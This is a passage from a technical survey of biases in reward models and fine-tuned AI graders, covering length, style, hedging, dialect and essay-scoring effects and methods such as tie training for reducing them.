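Most people who use a reward model download a finished one and can't repeat its training. They can still probe it by giving it responses that differ in a known way and comparing the scores. This takes little compute and doesn't require access to the training data, but it can't show where a bias came from. If a reward model marks down hedged answers, the annotators may have disliked hedging, the better responses in the training pairs may have happened to hedge less, or the base model may have leaned that way from the start. The scores would look the same in all three cases. Some released models share their training data or base model, and comparing them narrows the possibilities.

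### Length

Fein and colleagues probed five reward models. Three are recent Skywork models trained on the 26 million filtered pairs, and the fourth is a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI. The OpenAssistant project released the fifth in 2023 and based it on DeBERTa, an older language model.

To test whether length affects a reward model's choices, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B solve grade-school maths problems many times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then padded the correct solutions to about 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution equally often with or without the padding.

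| Reward model | Prefers the concise correct solution to the wrong one | Prefers the padded correct solution to the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The OpenAssistant model did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, so its 83.7% comes from scoring long answers higher, not from skill at maths. The four newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution was padded. Fein and colleagues think this happened because developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers.

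That may be right, but overcorrected data can't easily explain the largest drop. The Allen Institute's model was trained partly on Skywork 80K, and reward models trained on that set scored padded answers higher in the counterfactual tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Padding may simply look worse in a maths solution than in advice about exercise.

The newer models also don't penalize length itself. When Fein and colleagues had them score 64 ordinary solutions to each maths problem, the scores had almost no correlation with length (between −0.02 and 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the OpenAssistant model). On general requests, the three Skywork models slightly favoured longer responses. The newer models seem to penalize padding added to a solution that was already complete, and a person might well do the same after reading a 477-word answer to a school maths problem. This is a fault when it causes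 a wrong solution to score higher than a correct one.

### Style against substance

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model prefers a better response even when a worse one looks more impressive. As *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it, the test has about 1,330 prompts on chat, code, maths and safety. Each comes with three good responses and three bad ones, written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every good response with every bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

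- In the three "easy" comparisons, the good response has the more elaborate style.
- In the three "normal" ones, both have the same style.
- In the three "hard" ones, the bad response has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that judged only content would do equally well on all three groups. One that always picked the more elaborate response would score 100% on the easy group, about 50% on the normal group and 0% on the hard group. Its average would be 50%, the same as guessing, so the average alone doesn't show whether a reward model is guessing or favoring elaborate responses.

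The developers of RM-Bench tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024 and found that even the leading ones struggled to beat chance when style pointed the wrong way. Liu and colleagues later reported scores for two generations of Skywork models:

| Reward model | Training pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.2, Gemma 2 27B | 77,000 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 77,000 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
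| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 26 million | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 26 million | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 26 million | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |

The older Gemma-based model did worse than chance on the hard comparisons, while the best of its successors in this table got 86.5% with less than a third as many parameters. The two Llama-based models make a fairer comparison because they have the same base. The newer one scored 37 points higher on the hard comparisons, and the main change was the training set, although Liu and colleagues also changed some training settings. The base model still matters, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 16 points lower than the Llama one after training on the same 26 million pairs.

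Liu and colleagues take the smaller gaps between easy, normal and hard as a sign that the new data made the models less biased. But a reward model that gets better at spotting errors will also do better on hard comparisons, even if it likes elaborate style as much as before. A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Suppose a good response leads a bad one by m on average, in units of how much that lead varies from pair to pair, and a more elaborate style adds s. If the leads follow a normal distribution, then

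normal accuracy = Φ(m), easy accuracy = Φ(m + s), hard accuracy = Φ(m − s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For the older Gemma-based model, the scores imply an m of about 0.6 and an s of about 0.7, so style counted for slightly more than substance. For the newer Llama-based model, m is about 1.6 and s about 0.4. If only m had changed, the hard score would have risen from 42% to over 80%. If only s had changed, it would have stayed below 60%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from recognizing better answers, with a weaker taste for style as a smaller contribution.

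The newer model still prefers elaborate responses, since it scores 10 points higher on easy comparisons than on hard ones. This is compatible with its preference against padded maths solutions, because RM-Bench's elaborate responses add detail and formatting, while the padded solutions repeat what a complete solution already contained.

### Hedged answers

Fein and colleagues also compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", using four sets of questions on maths, reasoning and general knowledge. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The smallest Skywork model lost 30.6 points. The OpenAssistant model lost only 9.4, but its accuracy was only around 50% to begin with. On maths questions, the Llama-based Skywork model scored a hedged correct answer above a confident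 wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

It's reasonable to prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged one, but this preference hardly depends on whether the reward model can identify the correct answer. On maths questions, the four newer models preferred the plain version of the correct answer at least 99% of the time, whether or not they had ranked that answer first. The Allen Institute's model did much better on a set of general questions with plausible wrong answers, preferring the plain version 85% of the time when it had identified the correct answer and 24% when it hadn't.

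Annotators who miss errors in assertive text, as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment did, would probably produce this penalty. But annotators without that bias could also have produced it by following NVIDIA's instructions for HelpSteer2-Preference, which favoured expressions of uncertainty only when a question had no definite answer. All of these questions have one. The penalty could also have come from training responses in which hedging usually accompanied a mistake.

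### Suggested answers and answer order

The OpenAssistant model favoured a user's wrong suggestion on 63% of the questions it would otherwise have got right, a higher rate than any of the four newer models. The rate also varied by subject. For the Allen Institute's model, it was 76% on maths questions and 27% on general ones.

Reward models also sometimes stopped ranking the correct answer first when the user suggested it, although the user's agreement should give them no reason to change the ranking. The Llama-based Skywork model kept the correct answer first only 89% of the time, and the OpenAssistant model 60%. The OpenAssistant model was therefore about as likely to favor the user's answer when it was wrong as when it was right.

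The order of the possible answers in a question also affected all five models. The Llama-based Skywork model did 24 points better on maths questions when the correct answer came first than when it came last, though order made no difference on a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The other newer models also tended to favour the first answer, while the OpenAssistant model favoured the last. Developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions, so annotators are very unlikely to have taught them this bias directly. The base model is a more likely source, though a probe can't confirm it.

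### Resemblance to particular chatbots

Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of each of ten chatbots. For each chatbot, they calculated how probable the response was under that chatbot and subtracted the median for the other nine, so a high value means the response is more typical of that chatbot than of the rest. They then checked whether responses with high values got higher rewards.

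The correlations are weak on average, but all five reward models gave higher scores to responses typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. At 0.37, resemblance to one chatbot would account for about 14% of the variation in how a reward model ranks responses. The three Skywork models gave lower scores to responses typical of the old Llama 2 chatbots, while the OpenAssistant model scored them higher.

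The researchers call this contamination by style, and suggest that reward models may have picked up the habits of the chatbots in their training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the OpenAssistant model dates from 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed. It must be responding to traits that Qwen2.5 shares with other text. Qwen2.5 is also a much better chatbot than Llama 2, so responses that resemble its own may deserve higher scores, and the study doesn't control for quality.

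The two reward models built on Llama 3.1 preferred responses typical of Qwen2.5 to those typical of Llama 3.1, and the one built on Qwen3 0.6B gave slightly lower scores to responses typical of its own base model. The reward models therefore do not simply favour responses typical of their own model family.

### Dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 non-code pairs from RewardBench and used rule-based programs to translate the prompts and both responses from mainstream American English into African American Language. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

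Every model was less accurate on the translated pairs, by about 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One reward model preferred the response that refused when the question about the PIN was in mainstream English, but preferred the one that gave out a PIN in the translated version. Mire and colleagues suggest that accuracy dropped partly because preference datasets contain little African American Language. If so, poor stylistic coverage could lower accuracy even if the annotators didn't dislike the dialect.

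When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models also scored the mainstream version of a response above its translation into the dialect, so a policy trained with them would learn to answer in mainstream English. Whether that is a fault depends on what speakers want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. Such a preference would not justify the models' lower accuracy on the dialect.

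Some of the penalty may be for clumsy translation. Students who spoke the dialect rated the output of the program that respells words only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, although they thought it preserved meaning well. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 texts written by people, mostly tweets, nine models scored the African American Language version higher, six scored the mainstream version higher and two showed no clear difference. This test also has a weakness, because the tweets had no prompts and reward models are trained to score responses to prompts.

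Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found no consistent dialect penalty in ten other reward models from Skywork, the Allen Institute and a third developer. The test used 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both standard American English and African American Language. Elle paired both versions of each problem with the same answer and measured how much the answer's score changed.

| Type of problem | Average score with the standard question minus score with the dialect question |
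|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Maths | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The direction therefore depends on the task, and the effects are small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The direction also depends on the model. Skywork's Qwen3 8B model scored answers to standard questions 0.48 points higher, while its Llama 3.1 8B model scored them 0.22 points lower. Both were trained on the same 26 million pairs, so the labels alone can't have determined the direction.

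The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the responses, while Elle changed only the question, so a bias against responses in the dialect would appear only in the first study. The 17 models in *Rejected Dialects* are also older. Mire and colleagues' results were just as mixed when they used human-written text.

Another reason to expect unstable results from Elle's design is that Bradley–Terry training uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 2 points to the score of every response to one question would not change the training loss or the winner in best-of-n. The labels therefore barely constrain how a score shifts when only the question changes, and the shift could easily go one way for algorithms and the other way for planning. A drop in accuracy when comparing two responses to the same prompt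 is more worrying, because it changes what a policy learns.

Elle also scored single tokens as answers to the question that had revealed the contrast between "love" and "freedom", which asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher on average than tokens found only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate". This is weak evidence that the reward models favor dialect, because "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question regardless of dialect. But it does suggest that the models don't simply penalize dialect words wherever they appear.

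### Opinions and stereotypes

A reward model can also be closer to some people's opinions than to others'. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured this for seven reward models from 2024 or earlier, mainly with 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. The respondents fall into 60 overlapping groups, based on traits such as age, income, religion and politics.

For each question, the reward model scores every possible answer, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100%. Elle compares these with the percentage of a group's members who chose each answer. When the answers have a natural order, the distance between the two sets of percentages is the share of opinion that would have to move to make them match, multiplied by the number of steps it would have to move. Elle divides this distance by the largest possible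 distance and subtracts the result from 1 to get an alignment score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a question has four answers, from "very good" to "very bad". A reward model gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a group's members choose them 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. The distance between the two distributions is 1 step out of a possible 3, so the alignment is 0.67.

Alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group. In a PRISM-based version of the test, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was similar for all seven models, with an average correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The models matched people with incomes below $30,000, people in the South with less formal education and people who chose "Other" as their political party comparatively well. They matched some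 religious groups and people with more extreme political views worst.

The measure itself may have produced part of this pattern. A reward model that gave each of the four answers 25% would get an alignment of 0.83 with the group in the example, well above the 0.67 of the model that favored one answer. Reward models whose scores differ little from answer to answer will therefore seem well aligned with most people, especially with groups whose members disagree. People who have only a low income in common probably disagree more than people who share a strong ideology. The consistent ranking could mean that the reward models favor some of the same answers, or that several of them only slightly favor any answer.

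Elle also tested the models for stereotypes, and the results varied widely. Some questions in one test, BBQ, can't be answered from the text provided, such as which of two men planted a bomb when the text says only that one is Christian and the other Muslim. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. One reward model, Beaver, never chose that answer, while an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters, built on the language model Pythia, strongly favoured it. UltraRM, from the developers of UltraFeedback, was among the most accurate on BBQ. But in a second test, which offers a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype and an irrelevant one, UltraRM preferred the stereotyped sentence for every type of group. Some other models chose the irrelevant sentence about as often as each of the other two, so they may have shown no clear stereotype only because they didn't understand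 the text.

Describing a person in the prompt didn't bring the scores closer to the opinions of that person's group. Elle tried a short autobiography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question with the group as its answer. The effects were small, and most of the reward models matched the groups better without a description. A developer who wants one of these models to represent a group's opinions would probably have to retrain it on that group's preferences.

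## How well fine-tuned graders agree with people

Researchers who use a grader to measure chatbots mostly want to know whether it judges responses as a person would. They test this by having people and the grader judge the same responses and counting how often the verdicts match. The agreement rate depends heavily on who supplied the test labels and what the responses looked like.

### GPT-judge and its training set

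For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a popular misconception. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Checking every model's answers by hand was expensive, so they fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which they called GPT-judge, to classify answers as true or false.

Its training set contains about 6,900 true and false reference answers that the researchers wrote, and about 15,500 answers that language models wrote and the researchers labelled. People therefore wrote about 31% of the answers, and the same small team decided what counted as true in all of them.

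Lin and colleagues tested GPT-judge by repeatedly leaving one family of models out of the training set and checking the grader on that family's answers. They report an accuracy of 90–96%, but accuracy for individual models and prompts varies more widely. The last column gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common label, whatever the answer.

| Who wrote the answers | GPT-judge | Always giving the commoner label |
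|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 96.2% | 79.6% |
| The same model, prompted for long answers | 79.8% | 64.3% |
| UnifiedQA, 2.8 billion parameters | 91.1% | 53.9% |
| A person | 89.5% | 94% |

UnifiedQA's answers look very different from those of the GPT models, so 91.1% is a good result. The 89.5% for a person's answers is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of those answers were true and labelling every answer true would have scored higher.

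Lin and colleagues found that GPT-judge did poorly on answers of several sentences, which were rare in its training set, and often misjudged answers with qualifications. It marked as false a person's answer that the ugly duckling grows into a swan in Hans Christian Andersen's fictional tale. The researchers had labelled that answer true, so the error probably came from too few training examples in that style, not from annotator bias.

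Such mistakes matter less for comparing models, because some of them cancel out. GPT-judge got a fifth of the long answers wrong, but the share it labeled true, 40.5%, was close to the researchers' 35.7%. It also ranked the models within each family in the same order as the researchers did.

Even when a model family was left out of the training set, GPT-judge was trained on true and false answers to all 817 questions, including every question in its test. Lin and colleagues built it for these questions only, "with no need to generalize to new questions", so the 90–96% gives no reason to expect it to work on others.

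### When the same people label the test

GPT-judge's accuracy measures how well it predicts the verdicts of Lin and colleagues, who built it. They used a strict standard, under which claims that are true only within a belief system, such as astrology, count as false, and "No comment" counts as true. An outside researcher who checked 100 of the questions disagreed with the reference answers on 7%. Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the researcher's mistakes. But wherever their own verdicts were wrong, GPT-judge was scored as correct for repeating the error.

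Suppose one answer in ten is a confidently worded error that every annotator marks as correct, much as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study overlooked errors in assertive text. A grader that learned to overlook the same errors agrees with the annotators 100% of the time, while one that catches them agrees 90% of the time and looks worse. The annotators also agree with one another 100% of the time, so using their agreement as a benchmark doesn't expose the problem. High agreement between a grader and a group of people therefore doesn't rule out a bias they share.

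A grader can also agree with people more than they agree with one another just because it makes no random errors, without detecting anything they missed. Suppose three annotators each independently give the usual verdict on a response 80% of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise. Any two of them agree 68% of the time, while a grader that always gives the usual verdict agrees with each of them 80% of the time and with the majority of the three about 90% of the time.

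Raw percentages can mislead in another way, because some agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-judge's 96.2% agreement with people on GPT-3's ordinary answers corresponds to a kappa of about 0.88, and its 79.8% agreement on the long answers corresponds to a kappa of about 0.57.

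*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared percentage agreement with kappa for 21 prompted judges. On MT-Bench, a judge that agreed with people 85% of the time had a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance can't explain the whole drop, since 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. Ties probably explain much of the rest, because the percentage excluded pairs that people had called ties.

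### Graders trained on GPT-4's verdicts

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four graders fine-tuned to replace GPT-4 as a judge of chatbots. They list GPT-4 as the annotator for JudgeLM and Prometheus, GPT-3.5 for PandaLM, and people for Auto-J. Each grader came with its own test set, so the researchers ran all four on one another's tests and on MT-Bench, which has multi-turn conversations.

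| Grader | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test (correlation) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 | 48.7% |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 | 55.2% |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 | 51.7% |
| Prometheus 13B | 54.2% | 45.2% | 47.8% | 0.86 | 53.2% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 | 66.9% |

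JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus each beat the other fine-tuned graders on its own test, but Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's test. Prometheus did much worse at comparing two responses than at scoring one, even though the researchers let it score each response separately and then compared the scores. All four graders trailed GPT-4 by more than ten points on MT-Bench.

Prometheus was the only fine-tuned grader that clearly beat GPT-4 on the grader's own test. GPT-4 had supplied the labels for that test, so Prometheus matched GPT-4's earlier scores better than the version of GPT-4 in this study did. Fine-tuning had taught Prometheus how one annotator, GPT-4, used one scale, which helps it predict that annotator's scores but is much less useful elsewhere.

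The graders did worst on LLMBar, a test that includes pairs in which the wrong answer is more polished or more detailed. On the four sets of such pairs, they chose the correct answer 17–47% of the time, compared with 64–77% for GPT-4 and 50% for guessing. GPT-4 was the annotator for JudgeLM and Prometheus, so they are unlikely to have simply copied their preference for polish from it. They could have learned it because the more polished training responses were usually better, and polish was easier than quality for a small model to detect.

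Huang and colleagues then trained three new graders on each training set. The first was Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot that wrote out its verdict, the second was the same chatbot with a classifier attached, and the third was DeBERTa, an older model about a twentieth of the size. On the Prometheus test, the three graders' scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another, but only 0.62 to 0.63 with GPT-4's. On the JudgeLM test, they also matched one another far more closely than GPT-4.

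Some of this similarity is harmless, since graders that average out the random variation in the same labels will resemble one another. But it also means the larger model's general abilities added little. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier". The graders' response to new instructions supports this. When the researchers told JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, both kept to their usual format. Auto-J's results stayed about the same when the researchers asked it to judge only factual accuracy.

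A narrow grader can still save money on familiar cases. When the researchers used JudgeLM for the half of the cases where it was most confident and GPT-4 for the rest, average accuracy across four tests was 77.5%, compared with 69.7% for JudgeLM alone and 78.9% for GPT-4 alone.

### Newer graders and prompted judges

Developers have since tried to make fine-tuned graders more general. *J1* (2025) describes judges trained with reinforcement learning to reason before giving a verdict. Their developers tested them on five benchmarks, which include votes from Chatbot Arena and questions with checkable answers. Two of the benchmarks count a verdict only if the judge picks the right response whichever order the responses appear in. The five benchmarks are a much harder test than new examples in the training format. However, the developers also used one of them, RewardBench, to choose the final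 model, so its score on that benchmark is not independent.

Fine-tuning can also make judges more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that a measure of inconsistency fell from 0.530 to 0.245 when a model was fine-tuned into the judge M-Prometheus 3B. But a consistent judge can still be wrong. Norman and colleagues found that the prompted judge Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts, yet it favoured the response in one position, choosing it about 69% of the time.

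Fine-tuned graders can do worse on tasks that differ from their training. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to recognize lies told by language models. Given one lie and one truthful answer, the detectors rated the lie more suspicious about 95% of the time for types of lie they had trained on, but only 70–75% of the time for new types, and larger prompted models often did better. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) likewise advises against using specialized judges outside their specialty.

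Within a specialty, a small fine-tuned grader can still agree with people more closely than a much newer prompted judge does. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) used 9,615 replies from shopping chatbots. Three people had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The researchers left the base models' weights unchanged and trained only 32 extra vectors, placed before the prompt. On 1,941 new replies from the same benchmark, the adapted Qwen 3.5 9B matched people's ratings on all three qualities better than prompted GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did.

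The comparison favoured the adapted model, because its training and test labels followed the same scheme, while the two GPT models received only a short set of criteria. On toxicity, the unadapted Qwen model's agreement with people rose from −0.398 with the short criteria to 0.757 with the longer instructions that annotators had used, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama 3.1 8B had partly reversed the toxicity scale, and flipping its ratings raised its agreement from −0.539 to 0.391. A prompted judge may therefore disagree with people mainly because its prompt doesn't explain the scale they used.

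Janusko and colleagues also tested their toxicity graders on ToxiGen, a dataset with different texts and annotators. The best grader reached an agreement of 0.619, and the next best base model reached 0.410. Adaptation also helped on this new dataset, so the graders had learned something about toxicity in general. But the researchers say they can't separate that knowledge from the habits of the original annotators.

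Prompted judges are now strong enough that a developer needs a specific reason to fine-tune a grader for measurement. In tests by Norman and colleagues in spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.90 on RewardBench, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88 on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is correct. The choice of judge still depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench.

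### Agreement with experts

Professional work is a harder test, because experts often disagree about it. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had experts compare work from their own occupations, which took more than an hour per comparison on average. It also trained an experimental grader to imitate the experts on 220 tasks. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

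If guessing would produce 50% agreement, the experts were 21 points above chance and the grader was 16 points above it. The five-point difference is then about a quarter of the experts' margin above chance.

Prompted judges came closer to experts in *PRBench* (2025), a test of high-stakes professional reasoning. The judges and two experts marked whether responses to 101 tasks met each item on a list of criteria:

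| Judge | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |
| Another expert | 0.589 |

The two benchmarks test different tasks. Checking whether an answer mentions a particular risk is easier than deciding which of two reports is better, and the list already specifies what a good answer should contain. If the list leaves out something important, both the judge and the experts will overlook it. The results therefore don't show that prompting works better than fine-tuning for expert tasks.

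### Essay scorers and groups of writers

Essay scoring offers better evidence about bias because researchers often know something about the writers. They can check whether a grader that agrees with human raters overall makes different errors for different groups of writers.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on 480 essays from the English test TOEFL and tested it on 12,100 others. The new essays answered eight questions not used in training, and their writers had 11 first languages. The testing company ETS had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band, based on scores from at least two raters. The grader chose the same band for 77.8% of the essays, compared with the 54.3% it would have matched by calling every essay medium. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes larger errors more, was 0.70.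 The public data contain only the final bands, so outsiders can't calculate how often the raters agreed with one another.

Among essays that ETS had placed in the same band, the grader gave higher scores to those by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to those by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese, a difference that the overall figure does not show. On a five-point scale, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.21 for essays that ETS had rated low, 0.33 for medium and 0.30 for high. Of the essays that ETS had rated low, the grader moved up 52% of those in the European group and 34% of those in the East Asian group.

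Gayed notes that the European group may have written better essays within each band. The bands are wide, and 43% of the European group's essays were in the high band, compared with 22% of the East Asian group's. A rough calculation from these shares, assuming normally distributed scores in each group, gives a real gap of about 0.09 points in the medium band and almost none in the low band. Rating mistakes would make the expected gap larger, because an essay that raters placed too low is more likely to come from the stronger group. Real differences in quality could therefore explain part of the pattern, but probably not all of it.

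The number of training essays from each language doesn't explain the gap either. The set had 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, but the grader scored the Korean speakers' essays lower than average for their band and the Spanish speakers' higher. Gayed also cites a study by Liu, Qi and Lu in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 gave higher scores than human raters did to all four language groups studied, with the largest difference for German speakers. The two graders have different base models, so a peculiarity of Gemma is unlikely to be the whole cause.

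These comparisons measure only how far the grader departs from ETS's raters, so they would not reveal any harshness it had learned from them.

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no overall bias by gender, task or language in graders for a French exam. Small biases by task and language appeared only among essays on which the human raters had agreed weakly. In *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025), graders agreed with the reference scores better than human raters agreed with one another. But the paper also measured possible bias, using a standardized difference in average scores, and found a difference of −0.59 for people learning English. Marking up the essays' arguments and language errors for the grader only changed this to −0.54.

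The information a grader receives can also create a bias, even when the labels are the same. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) compares two versions of a small grader, one of which also received demographic details about each writer. That version gave several disadvantaged groups, including students with disabilities and English learners, higher scores than human raters had. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports a related problem in a prompted judge, which made larger errors on essays by non-native speakers when it had correctly identified the writers as non-native.

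## Attempts to remove learned biases

Correcting a bias can also help show what caused it. If a developer only reweights or relabels existing preference pairs and the bias shrinks, the original data must have helped sustain it. Adding new pairs gives weaker evidence, because enough pairs against a trait will outweigh a preference for it from any source, including the base model. Editing a finished reward model can show how the model represents a bias, but not where the bias came from.

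### Pairs in which the biased version loses

After diagnosing five traits, Bharadwaj and colleagues made new preference pairs to train against them. They took pairs from Skywork 80K in which neither response showed a given trait, then used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected response so that it did. The original chosen response remained the preferred one. They made 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each trait and fine-tuned the four reward models on them, one trait at a time.

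Averaged over the five traits, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the version with the trait fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The results for individual traits are less even:

| Trait | Change in how often models prefer the version with the trait | Change in disagreement with people |
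|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |

The fall in disagreement is statistically significant only for vagueness and jargon. These two traits account for the entire average improvement, since disagreement on the other three rose by an average of 1.7 points.

This is partly because, in every added pair, the rejected response is the one with the trait, which trains a reward model to penalize the trait rather than ignore it. That suits jargon, which the human judges mostly disliked. But the judges preferred structured answers about nine times in ten, and the models' preferences already matched theirs, so training against structure could only move the models away from human preferences.

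The method can handle several traits at once. When the researchers pooled 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, the models chose the padded version 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%. People chose it 33.7% of the time. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%.

Just 1,000 new pairs were enough to greatly weaken the models' preference for vague answers, but this is little evidence of what caused the preference. The labels in the Skywork sample didn't seem to favour vague answers.

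### Pairs with no winner

Tie training aims for indifference instead of dislike. Moya and colleagues add pairs of equally good responses that differ in style, and either pick the winner at random or include each pair twice with opposite labels. If m is the gap between the two scores, the average loss on such a pair is

−½ [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)]

The average loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal (m = 0) and 0.81 when they differ by 1 (m = 1), so training pushes the scores together. Because the responses are equally good, the grader can only do this by putting less weight on their other differences.

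In the hotel experiment in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, ordinary training left the model with 64% accuracy when irrelevant details pointed to the worse hotel. Adding ties equal to 30% of the training set raised this to 87% if the tied hotels differed a lot in those details, and to 77% if they didn't. Accuracy on pairs like those in training stayed at 91–92%. Both versions added the same amount of data, so the ten-point difference between them must come from how much the tied hotels differed in the irrelevant details.

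Ties can also reduce the weight on traits that nobody has thought of, as long as some tied responses differ in them, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues' method requires researchers to name each trait.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a tie. Suppose annotators give long answers an undeserved bonus of 0.12. They will see a tie when the long answer is worse by 0.12, and a grader trained on that tie will learn to keep the bonus. Training on ties can therefore remove the weight a grader gives to style because style correlates with quality, but it can't remove a bias of the people who chose the ties. A reader of the post suggested having careful judges choose ties for a dataset that hasty judges labelled. A co-author of the post agreed that this would reduce the grader's reliance on features that fool only the hasty judges.

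Some developers may already have suitable pairs. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA discarded pairs whose average verdict rounded to zero, and these might have served as ties. But an average of zero can also mean that annotators had strong but opposite preferences.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, report that adding tied pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO made models worse at translation and summarization. Performance held up when the researchers changed the formula to include a tie as a possible outcome.

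A developer can use fewer ties by choosing those where the model's two scores differ most. If a model already gives both responses the same score, training on the tie changes nothing. The push from a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the scores, so for the same difference in style, a tie with a gap of 2 pushes the model more than seven times as hard as one with a gap of 0.2. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on the ordinary pairs first, then add the ties with the largest gaps. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on the reversed hotel test was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties.

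The researchers also tried a task with real text, in which the safer of two responses always won and usually contained more of one emoji. When the safer response had fewer emojis instead, accuracy was 68.4% with chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones. In both tasks, the researchers could make ties automatically, by swapping irrelevant details or deleting emojis. It is harder to make two essays that are equally good but differ in style.

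### Changing the weight of existing pairs

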